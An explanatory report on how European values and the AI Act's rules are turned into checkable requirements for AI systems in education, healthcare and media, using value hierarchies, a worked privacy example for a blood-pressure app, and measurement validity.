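# How European values are turned into checkable properties of AI systems in education, healthcare and media

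## European values, AI systems and assurance

European law and policy require artificial intelligence (AI) to respect values such as human dignity, equality, privacy and democracy. A value is something there is reason to regard as good or worth protecting. People who agree on a value in general often disagree about how it applies to a particular exam-marking program or hospital scanner. Anyone checking such a system therefore needs a requirement, which is a property of the system or its use stated precisely enough to check. For example, an assessor who cannot check equality directly can compare the marks that an exam-marking program gives to equally good essays by native and non-native speakers.

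The EU's main statute on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its stated aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The values behind it come from older texts.

### The Treaty and the Charter

Article 2 of the consolidated Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2008) lists six founding values: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including minority rights. It also describes the member states as sharing a society marked by pluralism, tolerance, non-discrimination, justice, solidarity and equality between women and men. The article does not define any of these terms or mention privacy.

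Article 2 does have legal force. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union found a separate breach of the article for the first time in an action against a member state (*Values of the European Union*, 2026). The case concerned a 2021 Hungarian law restricting content that portrays homosexuality or gender reassignment, which Hungary defended as protection for children. The Court accepted that a child's best interests can justify restrictions on content and that states have some discretion to decide what harms minors. It objected that this law treated every such portrayal as harmful, whatever it contained. The breach of Article 2 rested on a coordinated series of discriminatory measures that the Court called manifest and particularly serious. Given that high threshold, and because the defendant was a state, it seems very unlikely that a court would use Article 2 alone to decide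 whether a marking program is fair.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) is easier to work with. It groups rights under six titles (dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice), and the European Union's *Declarations annexed to the Final Act of the Intergovernmental Conference* (2020) confirm that it is legally binding. Privacy appears here, as respect for private life in Article 7 and protection of personal data in Article 8. Article 8 is also closer to something an assessor could use, because it requires personal data to be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. It also gives people the right to see the data about them and have errors corrected, and requires an independent authority to check compliance. Other articles cover education (14), health care (35), and freedom of expression and media pluralism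 (11). Article 21 prohibits discrimination, and Article 24 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration.

Under Article 51, the Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. Most of these rights therefore apply to software companies indirectly, through legislation such as the AI Act that turns them into duties for companies.

### The seven requirements and ALTAI

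Between the treaties and the Act came a set of voluntary guidelines. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published a draft that December and received more than 500 comments on it. The final version appeared in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises its central idea: trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines start from fundamental rights and derive four ethical principles from them, which *Towards a responsible innovation*, a report by Interpol and the UN crime research institute UNICRI, lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From there the group arrived at seven requirements:

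1. human agency and oversight, so that people can decide for themselves and step in when needed
2. technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack and accurate results
3. privacy and data governance, which covers how an organisation protects and manages its data
4. transparency, or being able to trace and explain what the system did and tell users about it
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, from avoiding unfair bias to designing for accessibility
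6. societal and environmental well-being, with effects on jobs and on democracy among its subjects
7. accountability, through audits and the management of risks

These are requirements only in a loose sense. An assessor cannot check a system for "transparency", for example, until someone has decided who should be able to see what.

To bring the headings closer to practice, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* in July 2020, after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. ALTAI is a self-assessment questionnaire. Under human agency, for instance, developers state whether they have procedures to stop users relying too heavily on the system. Under oversight, they state whether there is a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. Many of the questions are of this type. A truthful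 yes establishes that a procedure exists, but doctors in a hospital with such a procedure could still rely too heavily on the system.

The group recommended that organisations first assess effects on fundamental rights, then have a mixed team, including the front-line staff who will work with the system, fill in the list. It let organisations choose the relevant questions and add their own to suit their sector. It did not guarantee that a system assessed this way would meet the seven requirements. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now credited the 2019 guidelines with basing their ethical principles on human rights, but noted that such guidelines are always voluntary.

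The seven requirements do not correspond exactly to the treaty values, so the matching below is an interpretation, and other readers could match some of them differently.

| Requirement (2019) | Nearest values and rights | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Freedom, human dignity | Good for agency; oversight is a means of protecting it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Rights to life, integrity and health care (Charter 2, 3, 35) | Loose: an engineering property that serves several rights |
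| Privacy and data governance | Human rights; private life and personal data (Charter 7, 8) | Close for privacy; data quality is a further matter |
| Transparency | Rule of law, democracy; access to one's data (Charter 8) | Loose: neither text has a general right to transparent technology |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equality, non-discrimination, pluralism (Charter 21) | Close, though "fairness" is wider |
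| Societal and environmental well-being | Democracy, solidarity; environmental protection (Charter 37) | Loose: several different goods under one heading |
| Accountability | Rule of law; right to an effective remedy (Charter 47) | Partial: internal risk management is no remedy for the person harmed |

Well-being is an especially awkward case because Article 3 of the treaty text of the European Union (2020) makes the well-being of Europe's peoples an aim of the Union alongside the promotion of its values, and so seems to treat it as separate from those values. Democracy, by contrast, is one of the six founding values, yet ALTAI gives it no heading of its own, only part of a subsection on society at large under the sixth requirement. This matters little for a diagnostic tool, but for a system that selects news, it puts what may be the central value near the bottom of the list.

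### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act is binding, and its requirements depend on the risk of each use. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the full text, as it has stood since summer 2026, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm and some forms of social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but carry most of the Act's duties, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems, such as those that generate synthetic images or text, have transparency duties under Article 50. The rest face few specific rules. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products.

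A system can be high-risk in either of two ways. The first, based on product law, applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second applies to systems whose uses appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to evaluate someone. The company selling the system first judges whether the exception applies. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission was required to issue guidance on these questions by 2 February 2026, and its *Draft Commission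 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May.

The Act also divides duties between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. If a company sells an exam marker to a school, the company is the provider and the school is the deployer. A school that builds its own marker and puts it into service is also a provider. The Act calls the pupils "affected persons". This division of roles makes it harder to check for a value, because doing so usually requires both the provider's knowledge of the system and the deployer's knowledge of the classroom.

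Education, healthcare and media fall under these rules very differently.

Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. An automatic exam marker clearly falls under the second. A program that explains photosynthesis without evaluating anyone probably falls outside all four. The Act bans AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

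Most medical AI enters by the product route, through the EU's regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Annex III adds a few health-related uses directly, among them deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, and emergency triage. Since device law already regulates safety, the 2026 amendments allow the Commission to limit overlapping duties where the older law protects people at least as well. It must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. (The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives 2028, but the legal text has 2027.)

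Annex III does not list media as a separate area. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A feed that ranks news by what readers are likely to click is not intended for that, whatever its effects. Most media uses are therefore not high-risk, though they may still carry transparency duties, for instance for synthetic images. When AI is part of a very large online platform, it is assessed first under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires its own risk assessments and audits.

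### The timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both dates. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

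| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Most rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
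| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Two tools in the same hospital can therefore face different deadlines. The rules apply to an emergency triage system from December 2027, and to scan-reading software from August 2028 if it qualifies as high-risk through medical device law.

A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In December 2026, a company can sell a new exam-marking system in the EU without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection law and the Act's bans already apply.

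### What assurance means

Assurance means producing and communicating evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about a system. For example, a head teacher, a regulator or parents might need evidence that an AI exam marker does not penalise pupils for writing in a second language. The evidence has to suit the claim and be in a form that these people can examine. Several related activities contribute to assurance and are easily confused with it.

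Testing produces part of the evidence. A tester runs the marker on a set of essays and compares the results with a threshold. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to set metrics and thresholds beforehand that suit the system's intended purpose. An audit checks whether an organisation does what it is supposed to do. In one of the Act's procedures, an outside body visits the provider periodically to confirm that it still follows its approved quality management system, then writes a report. For certification, the same body examines the technical file and issues a certificate stating its conclusions and any conditions.

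Conformity assessment is the legal term for the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in the relevant part of the AI Act. In one of the procedures, which is entirely internal, the provider checks its own quality management, its own technical documentation, and whether its development process matches that documentation. Where an outside examiner is involved, it is a "notified body", an organisation officially designated for the task. The 2026 amendments added a list of the system types for which such bodies can seek designation. The list covers biometric systems and regulated products, including medical devices, but has no entry for education. The provider of an exam marker will therefore carry out its own assessment, while a high-risk diagnostic device must be assessed by an outside body.

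A favourable conformity assessment supports only the claim that the system meets the Act's requirements. Parents may also want to know, for example, whether a teacher will review a disputed mark and how quickly. A school can offer assurance about this too, but it needs its own evidence because the software's certificate does not cover it.

### Why the sector matters

A claim that a system "respects equality" is too vague for any of these procedures. Someone first has to work out what equality requires in the setting where people will use the system. Philosophers of technology represent this move from the general to the particular as a values hierarchy. The AI Act leaves room for it, because providers must take the system's intended purpose into account when they meet the Act's requirements, and their data must reflect the setting in which the system will operate.

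For an AI system that marks exams, equality suggests that work of the same quality should get the same mark whoever wrote it, so the system should ignore the pupil's sex and family background. A diagnostic tool that ignored sex could be dangerous, since some diseases present differently in women and men. Equality there more plausibly concerns results, for instance that the tool does not miss more cancers in one group of patients than in another, and developers may have to use the characteristics that the exam marker must ignore. Neither reading applies well to a news feed. Sending every reader the same stories would treat them all alike but could still leave a minority almost invisible. An editor might instead want some share of the feed to come from smaller communities or outlets. How large that share should be is contested, and a government cannot simply settle it by decree, because Article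 11 of the Charter protects the flow of information from interference by public authorities.

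## How a value becomes a requirement that can be checked

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, introduced the values hierarchy in 2013. He meant it for engineers of any kind, and his examples include hen houses and biofuels. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) applies it to AI and puts four values from the EU Charter at the top: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity.

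### From value to requirement

In *Design for values* (2024), van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation from specification. Conceptualisation means working out what a value is, usually by defining or analysing it. Specification means working out what it takes to respect that value in a particular context, and it results in norms and requirements. Unlike much of conceptualisation, specification requires local knowledge, such as who opens a patient's record during a night shift and why.

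Designers can skip conceptualisation without noticing. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on one of van de Poel's lectures, repeats an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A team building privacy into a hospital records system lets each member of staff see only certain fields. A critic might reply that privacy means control over information about oneself, in which case only the patient should have access by default. The team's engineering may be perfect, but it has adopted one conception of privacy without considering whether it is the right one. The report also criticises van de Poel's usual diagram for having only three levels (values, norms and design requirements) and proposes a fourth, for the chosen conception of the value. This seems right, since a different conception can change the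 norms and requirements that follow from it.

The lecture used hen housing to show how the levels connect. The value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and another is that there should be laying nests. "Enough" is too vague to check, so the living-space norm leads to requirements that an inspector can check with a tape measure: at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

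One can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. Van de Poel's lecture slides, also titled *Design for values*, include a hierarchy for biofuels in which one requirement is that the crop be non-edible. This is meant to keep food prices down, which matters for justice among people alive today, which is part of sustainability. Without that explanation, the requirement looks arbitrary. If nobody can say what a requirement is for, it may be left over from an earlier product, or it may serve a value that nobody has written down.

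Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four relations that "for the sake of" can express. The lower element can be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it. In a health app, for example, deleting old records is a means to privacy, and removing an advertising tracker removes an obstacle to it.

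Van de Poel sets conditions on each step from value to norm to requirement. A norm must be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. Giving hens living space is an appropriate response to animal welfare but not a sufficient one, because they also need somewhere to lay. A requirement must be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what the goal is and what people must do to reach it. In his slides, he expresses the overall condition by asking whether meeting the requirements counts as respecting the value.

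Someone at the 2018 lecture asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Many people would say no, even if the cage met the 450 cm² requirement. Van de Poel agreed that the choice of what to design matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it. The same limit applies to AI. An assessor can work through a hierarchy for an AI system that marks exams without asking whether a school should use one.

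At the lowest level, requirements can be precise enough for software to compare them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a medical body sensor network. It states values as goals alongside the system's ordinary functions, then turns them into rules that a program can check for errors in form and for conflicts. This is useful early in a design, when changes are easier to make. However, finding a conflict between two rules does not show whether either rule is an adequate reading of the value.

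### One health app, three meanings of privacy

Van de Poel's main example for AI-era products is an e-health app. He describes it only in outline, so the details and figures below are illustrations. Suppose people with high blood pressure use the app to record their readings, symptoms and medication, and an AI model warns them when a reading looks dangerous. Everyone agrees that the app should respect privacy, but Van de Poel finds at least three conceptions of informational privacy in the moral and legal literature.

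If privacy is understood as secrecy, information about a person is private when other people do not know it. On this view, the app should collect as little personal data as its main functions allow, store it anonymously where possible, and delete it after a while.

On the control conception, privacy means that people decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. This is the idea behind informed consent in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The app needs a screen where users can make and revise these decisions, and a database that records them. The app could hold a great deal of data and still respect privacy in this sense.

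Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing in ways that are appropriate to the setting. Most people find it appropriate to share medical data with a doctor but not with an employer. To judge a flow, one has to state five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data, and the condition under which it moves. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a patient who shares their own medical data with a doctor for a check-up. If any of the five is missing, the analysis is inconclusive. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) shows why with the example of a fitness tracker user who might happily send their data to a doctor but consider it a privacy violation if the data went to an insurer.

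The app's designers would have to find out beforehand which flows people accept, for example through surveys, and build them in. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) adapts a survey method that had already measured how acceptable people found 3,840 flows from connected devices in the home. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) adds a step in which designers turn the answers into rules that a system can enforce, then question people again about those rules. Under the theory, a new flow that breaks an existing norm can still be acceptable. Deciding whether it is requires a judgement, which can't be read from a log file, about who gains, who loses and whether the flow serves the purposes of healthcare.

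| Conception | Norm for the app | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nobody learns more about patients than the app needs to work | The company's server receives only readings, symptoms and medication, without names, and deletes them after 90 days | Enter data for 100 invented patients and search the server, then search again after 90 days. Pass: no names or other data, and nothing left at the end |
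| Control | Patients decide who sees their data and why | The app sends nothing to a recipient until the patient opts in, and stops within an hour of a withdrawal | Refuse and withdraw each permission and count what the app still sends. Ask 100 new users who receives their data. Pass: zero transmissions and at least 90 correct answers |
| Contextual integrity | Health data moves as patients and clinicians expect | Every transmission matches a list of accepted flows, and dangerous readings reach the patient's clinic within ten minutes | Log all transmissions and enter 100 dangerous readings. Pass: nothing outside the list, and at least 99 readings arrive on time |

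Suppose three companies build the app. The first version, the sealed app, keeps all data on the phone, erases it after 90 days and cannot send anything. The menu app asks permission separately for each possible recipient, including the user's employer, and explains the options well. It stores full names on the company's server and keeps records there for ten years. The clinic app sends every reading, with the patient's name, to the patient's own clinic through the company's server, which keeps a copy. Patients and clinicians accept this route, so it is on the list of accepted flows. The app sends nothing to anyone else and never asks permission.

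| Design | Secrecy tests | Control tests | Contextual integrity tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed app | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Menu app | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Clinic app | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All three companies could truthfully advertise that their app had passed a privacy test. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) points out that contextual integrity is also violated if patients cannot tell their doctors about their health, so the sealed app fails even though it reveals little. The menu app fails, even for users who agreed, because employers are not on the list.

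Article 8 of the Charter does not settle which conception to use, because it allows other legal bases besides consent, which suggests control. A fourth company might come close to meeting all the requirements by sending only dangerous readings, under a code instead of a name, to clinics that patients have approved. But if a patient refuses and then records a dangerous reading, the app must not alert the clinic under the control requirement but must do so under the contextual integrity requirement.

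### Whether the tests measure privacy

The control tests are flawed, because the sealed app passes them while giving patients very little control. The app sends nothing without permission, and its users can correctly answer that nobody receives their data. But a patient who wants to show her doctor the readings has no way to send them.

Social scientists have long dealt with this sort of problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to computer science. Socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness are unobservable constructs, so researchers infer them from things they can observe, such as income or test scores. Every such inference rests on assumptions. The paper treats fairness as an unobservable construct too. Privacy is also one, under any of the three conceptions.

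Even measuring height involves assumptions. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus some error, or ĥ = h + ε. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. Heights reported on dating websites are biased because men exaggerate more often and by more than women do, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. The app's quiz could have a similar flaw. Users who found the consent screen confusing are probably also more likely to skip the quiz, so adding more volunteers would not correct an inflated average score.

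A measure must be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated under similar conditions. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, under a statistical model meant to measure teacher effectiveness. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. For the app, an assessor could give the same users the quiz again after a month. If the number of correct answers fell from 92 to 60, the quiz might be unreliable, or the users might have forgotten what they agreed to. In the second case, the quiz would be working properly by detecting a real loss of control.

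AI components make reliability harder to achieve. Suppose the app includes a chatbot, and a tester poses as an employer and asks for an employee's latest reading. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn that small changes in wording can change a language model's response, so one refusal is weak evidence that the chatbot protects the data. The tester would need to try many phrasings and report how often the chatbot disclosed the reading.

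Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and a reliable measure can still have low validity. Suppose the company measures control by the share of users who tap "agree". If the figure were 97% every month, the measure would be very reliable, but an assessor would learn little about control from it because many people tap "agree" without reading.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity and say that validity is always a matter of degree. Face validity only means that the measurements look plausible, and the quiz probably has it. Content validity means that the measurements cover the whole construct. The control tests fail here because they check whether patients can refuse to share but not whether they can choose to share. A better version, which the sealed app would fail, would ask users to send a reading to their doctor and count how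 many succeed.

Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with others that researchers already trust, such as careful interviews about what users understood. Discriminant validity concerns whether the measure also picks up something else. Quiz scores, for example, might partly reflect reading ability. For predictive validity, users who do well on the quiz should also be more likely to update their permissions when they change doctors. For hypothesis validity, the scores should support well-founded hypotheses, such as that a clearer consent screen improves understanding. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. If the company's sales depended on the quiz, it could coach users on the answers without giving them any more control.

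Failures of validity can do serious harm in healthcare. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need, but it measured need by the cost of their care. Black patients had generated much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, so even software that predicted costs perfectly could choose the wrong patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

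Researchers trying to measure privacy have made similar mistakes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that used contextual integrity to evaluate language models. Eight measured something else, such as leaks of "sensitive" data, data minimisation or compliance with a statute. The sealed app would do well on a leak test even though it fails patients by the standards of contextual integrity. Legal compliance also differs from privacy, since photographing a stranger on a train may be lawful and still violate their privacy.

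A log of transmissions also does not show what a recipient can infer from them. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that appropriate data flows may still lead to inappropriate ones when a model draws inferences from them. A list of prescribed drugs, for instance, might reveal a diagnosis that the patient never shared. The contextual integrity tests in the table would not detect this. If another AI system graded the results, it would need checking too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models used as judges in these same terms.

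It helps to separate arguments about the concept from arguments about the instrument used to measure it, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Position*. Their example is measuring how much demeaning text an AI system produces. Researchers first decide which social groups to consider and what counts as demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals, and then count how often it occurs. If the definition leaves out common slurs, more careful counting will not fix it. Wallach and colleagues add that people without technical training can take part in the argument about the concept. A patients' association, for example, can debate whether privacy means control without knowing how to read a server log.

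### Objections and replies

Van de Poel accepts that the steps from a value to a requirement are not deductions. In a 2018 lecture he translated "enough living space" into 450 cm² per hen. In a 2020 lecture, reported in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, he translated much the same norm into 1,100 cm². Two competent design teams are likely to differ as well. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* states that no route from value to requirement is exclusive or exhaustive.

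In a 2018 lecture, van de Poel suggested asking each stakeholder for a value hierarchy and comparing them to see whether people disagree about the conception of the value, a norm, a requirement or the trade-offs. The dispute over COMPAS, an American program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, shows why this is useful. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had their figures right, and mathematicians later showed that a program like this cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides held different conceptions of fairness, and that the mathematics hid this from the people most affected.

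I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

The conditions of appropriateness and sufficiency still rule out some specifications. For example, a blue login screen does nothing for privacy under any of the three conceptions. But when several specifications are adequate, someone has to choose between them, and a test result means little to a reader who does not know which one was chosen.

Another worry is that what is easy to measure will gradually replace what matters. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead, typically records of which of two answers a person liked better. Preferences are much easier to collect than values, but they are not the same thing. In an example from van de Poel's slides, the fact that a car is safe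 gives people a reason to favour it, while the fact that it is red probably does not, even though some buyers prefer red. The sample somewhat exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four influential works, all closely tied to training on human preferences. Independent evidence for the worry comes from American school districts, where judging teachers by their pupils' test scores encouraged them to teach to the test.

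Defenders of the hierarchy can answer that reading it upwards guards against this. A team that regularly asks what its quiz is for should notice when coaching has made the scores meaningless, and outsiders can use the team's written reasons to hold it to account. But this only works if teams do it, and there is little evidence that they do. Van de Poel himself writes that there are few good examples of applying such methods to several values through a whole design process and systematically evaluating the result. He also says that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values. Without them, a passed test supports a narrower claim than "this app respects privacy".

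Finally, values and their meanings can change after a product's release, so a specification that was adequate at launch may not stay adequate. Van de Poel proposed a classification of such changes in *Design for value change* (2018). Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, illustrate its five kinds:

1. A new value emerges, as sustainability did in the design of energy technology.
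2. An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines when studies found that their noise could harm people living nearby.
3. Priorities shift. Car designers once concentrated on drivers and passengers, and now give more weight to cyclists and pedestrians.
4. The meaning of a value changes. People felt that Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, invaded their privacy even when it was not recording, which suggests that privacy is partly about shared space as well as data.
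5. The specification changes. When the EU outlawed battery cages, hen housing had to meet new requirements, although animal welfare was neither a new value nor necessarily a more important one.

The blood pressure app could run into several of these. If frequent warnings made patients anxious, mental health would matter too, although the designers had thought mainly about privacy and safety. An alarm that goes off in a meeting could reveal a patient's illness to everyone in the room without sending any data, and none of the tests in the table would detect this.

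Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend trying to anticipate such changes, experimenting on a small scale before a wide release, and monitoring values throughout the product's life. They also suggest designs that are easy to modify or that people can use in different ways. Another strategy is value robustness, which means choosing a design that remains good enough if people later rank, define or specify the values differently. For the app, this favours the fourth company's design, with its few coded readings and approved clinics. It might not be the best choice under any single conception of privacy, but it would need the least rebuilding if the prevailing conception changed.

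## Whose values are counted and how they are found out

The makers of the blood pressure app had to choose between several conceptions of privacy. Asking patients which one they preferred would have been useful, but a survey shows what people value, which can differ from what they have reason to value and from what the law protects.

### Valued, valuable and protected by law

Suppose a popular secondary school uses an AI system to rank applicants. The school surveys local parents, and 70% say they want extra points for children who speak the national language at home. If the survey is accurate, most of these parents do value giving those children an advantage.

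Whether the rule's supporters have reason to value it depends on the arguments. Parents might say that lessons move faster when everyone speaks the language well. Good lessons are worth wanting, but the rule is a poor way to get them, since a child who speaks Turkish at home may be fluent in the school's language. The rule also penalises children for something they did not choose. Many supporters would probably object if they moved abroad and a school there applied it to their own children.

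Article 21 of the EU Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language and ethnic origin, though a court might decide the case under national law instead. Under either law, a large majority would not by itself justify the rule.

The school can still learn from the survey that parents are worried about the pace of lessons, and it could respond with extra language teaching.

The law is also an imperfect guide to what is valuable. Hungary's restrictions on portrayals of homosexuality were in force for years before the Court of Justice found that they breached the EU's founding values. Experts who talk about what people "have reason to value" may mean what they, the experts, value. The best protection against this is for experts to state their reasons in public, where the people affected can answer.

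Researchers add to the confusion by using the word "value" in different senses. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition common in the social sciences, where a value is a belief about desirable goals or conduct that guides people's judgements and that they rank against their other values. A list of such values describes people, and it becomes a list of standards for an AI system only after someone has argued that the system ought to meet them.

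### Asking people

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for technology in general, includes an analysis of stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. For the admissions system, the office staff are direct stakeholders, while the applicants and the neighbouring schools that will teach the children it turns away are indirect ones. The analysis identifies whose views to seek but not what those views are, and the designers can easily overlook a stakeholder.

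Interviews are better for finding out what people mean and why they think it. A member of staff might explain that she ignores the ranking when a family has just fled a violent home. But researchers usually interview too few people to estimate how common a view is, and interviewees may give the answers that sound most respectable.

In Q-methodology, each participant sorts the same set of statements, perhaps thirty of them, on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid has only a few places at each end, so participants cannot rate everything as very important. Researchers then correlate each person's whole arrangement with everyone else's and look for clusters. Parents who would all tick "fairness matters" in a survey might split into one cluster that wants a strict formula because it is predictable and another that wants room for hardship cases. The method is good at revealing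 distinct viewpoints but gives little evidence of how many people hold each one, because the participants are few and researchers pick them for variety.

Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen (2024), in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, plan to use a related technique to build a toolbox for government AI. Experts will first shorten a list of public values over several anonymous rounds, keeping a value only if a majority supports it in at least two consecutive rounds. They will then compare the remaining values in pairs, choosing the more important of each, until the ranking stops changing. This produces a single ranking, whereas an ordinary Q study keeps different viewpoints separate, and a value that matters greatly to a minority could be dropped early. The choice of participants is a bigger problem. The plan cites the Dutch child benefit scandal,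 in which algorithms wrongly classified parents as fraudsters, but it gives parents like them no part in the ranking or the interviews. The ranking is for experts in ethics, AI and e-government, and the interviews are with developers, public servants and other specialists.

Citizen dialogues bring in people without technical training and let them respond to one another. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tried them in response to ethics frameworks written by experts. *When values are in dispute* (2025) reviews three cases from the past ten years: wearable health sensors, connected and automated vehicles, and AI in government. For the AI case, the JRC drew on *The Future of Government 2030+*, a foresight study in which Vesnic-Alujevic, Stoermer and colleagues (2019) developed citizens' discussions into scenarios.

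In each case the JRC team first described the values implicit in the usual accounts of the technology. Citizens then discussed its intended and actual uses, the benefits its promoters promised, and the way of life it would help to create. Citizens discussing wearable sensors could therefore ask whether people want constant monitoring at all, a question that a data security checklist would not include.

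The team found that the invitation to talk prompted critical thinking about embedded values in all three cases. This is good evidence that citizens can examine the values in a technology when given the chance, but not that a different group would reach the same views.

Discussion can also reveal conditions that a simple question about acceptance would miss. Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish organisation that promotes dialogue about science, reports on game workshops from TechEthos, an EU project on emerging technologies. After the workshops, over 70% of participants were excited about how the technologies might develop and about 50% were at least slightly concerned, so roughly a fifth or more must have been both. Participants tended to accept a technology only if certain conditions were met.

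### Detecting values in text

Dialogues are slow, and no government can hold one for every policy. In its ValuesML project, the JRC uses machine learning to look for values in news articles and party manifestos. The project aims to help policymakers understand citizens' values, according to *ValuesML*, its page on the Commission website Knowledge4Policy. The JRC plans to build the resulting program into Europe Media Monitor, its news-tracking system.

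The project uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, tend to go together. Values on opposite sides, such as achievement and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to conflict. Studies in more than 80 countries support the scheme. None of the 19 values is called privacy or transparency, so an assessor of AI systems could not use the results directly.

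*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, which consist of 2,354 news articles and 294 manifesto excerpts in nine languages, with 74,231 sentences in total. Sixty-six annotators, all with research experience in values, marked passages that expressed one of the 19 values and recorded which one. They also noted whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. For example, a claim that a policy threatens public safety presents societal security as constrained. Most of the texts had two annotators each, and more experienced curators settled their disagreements.

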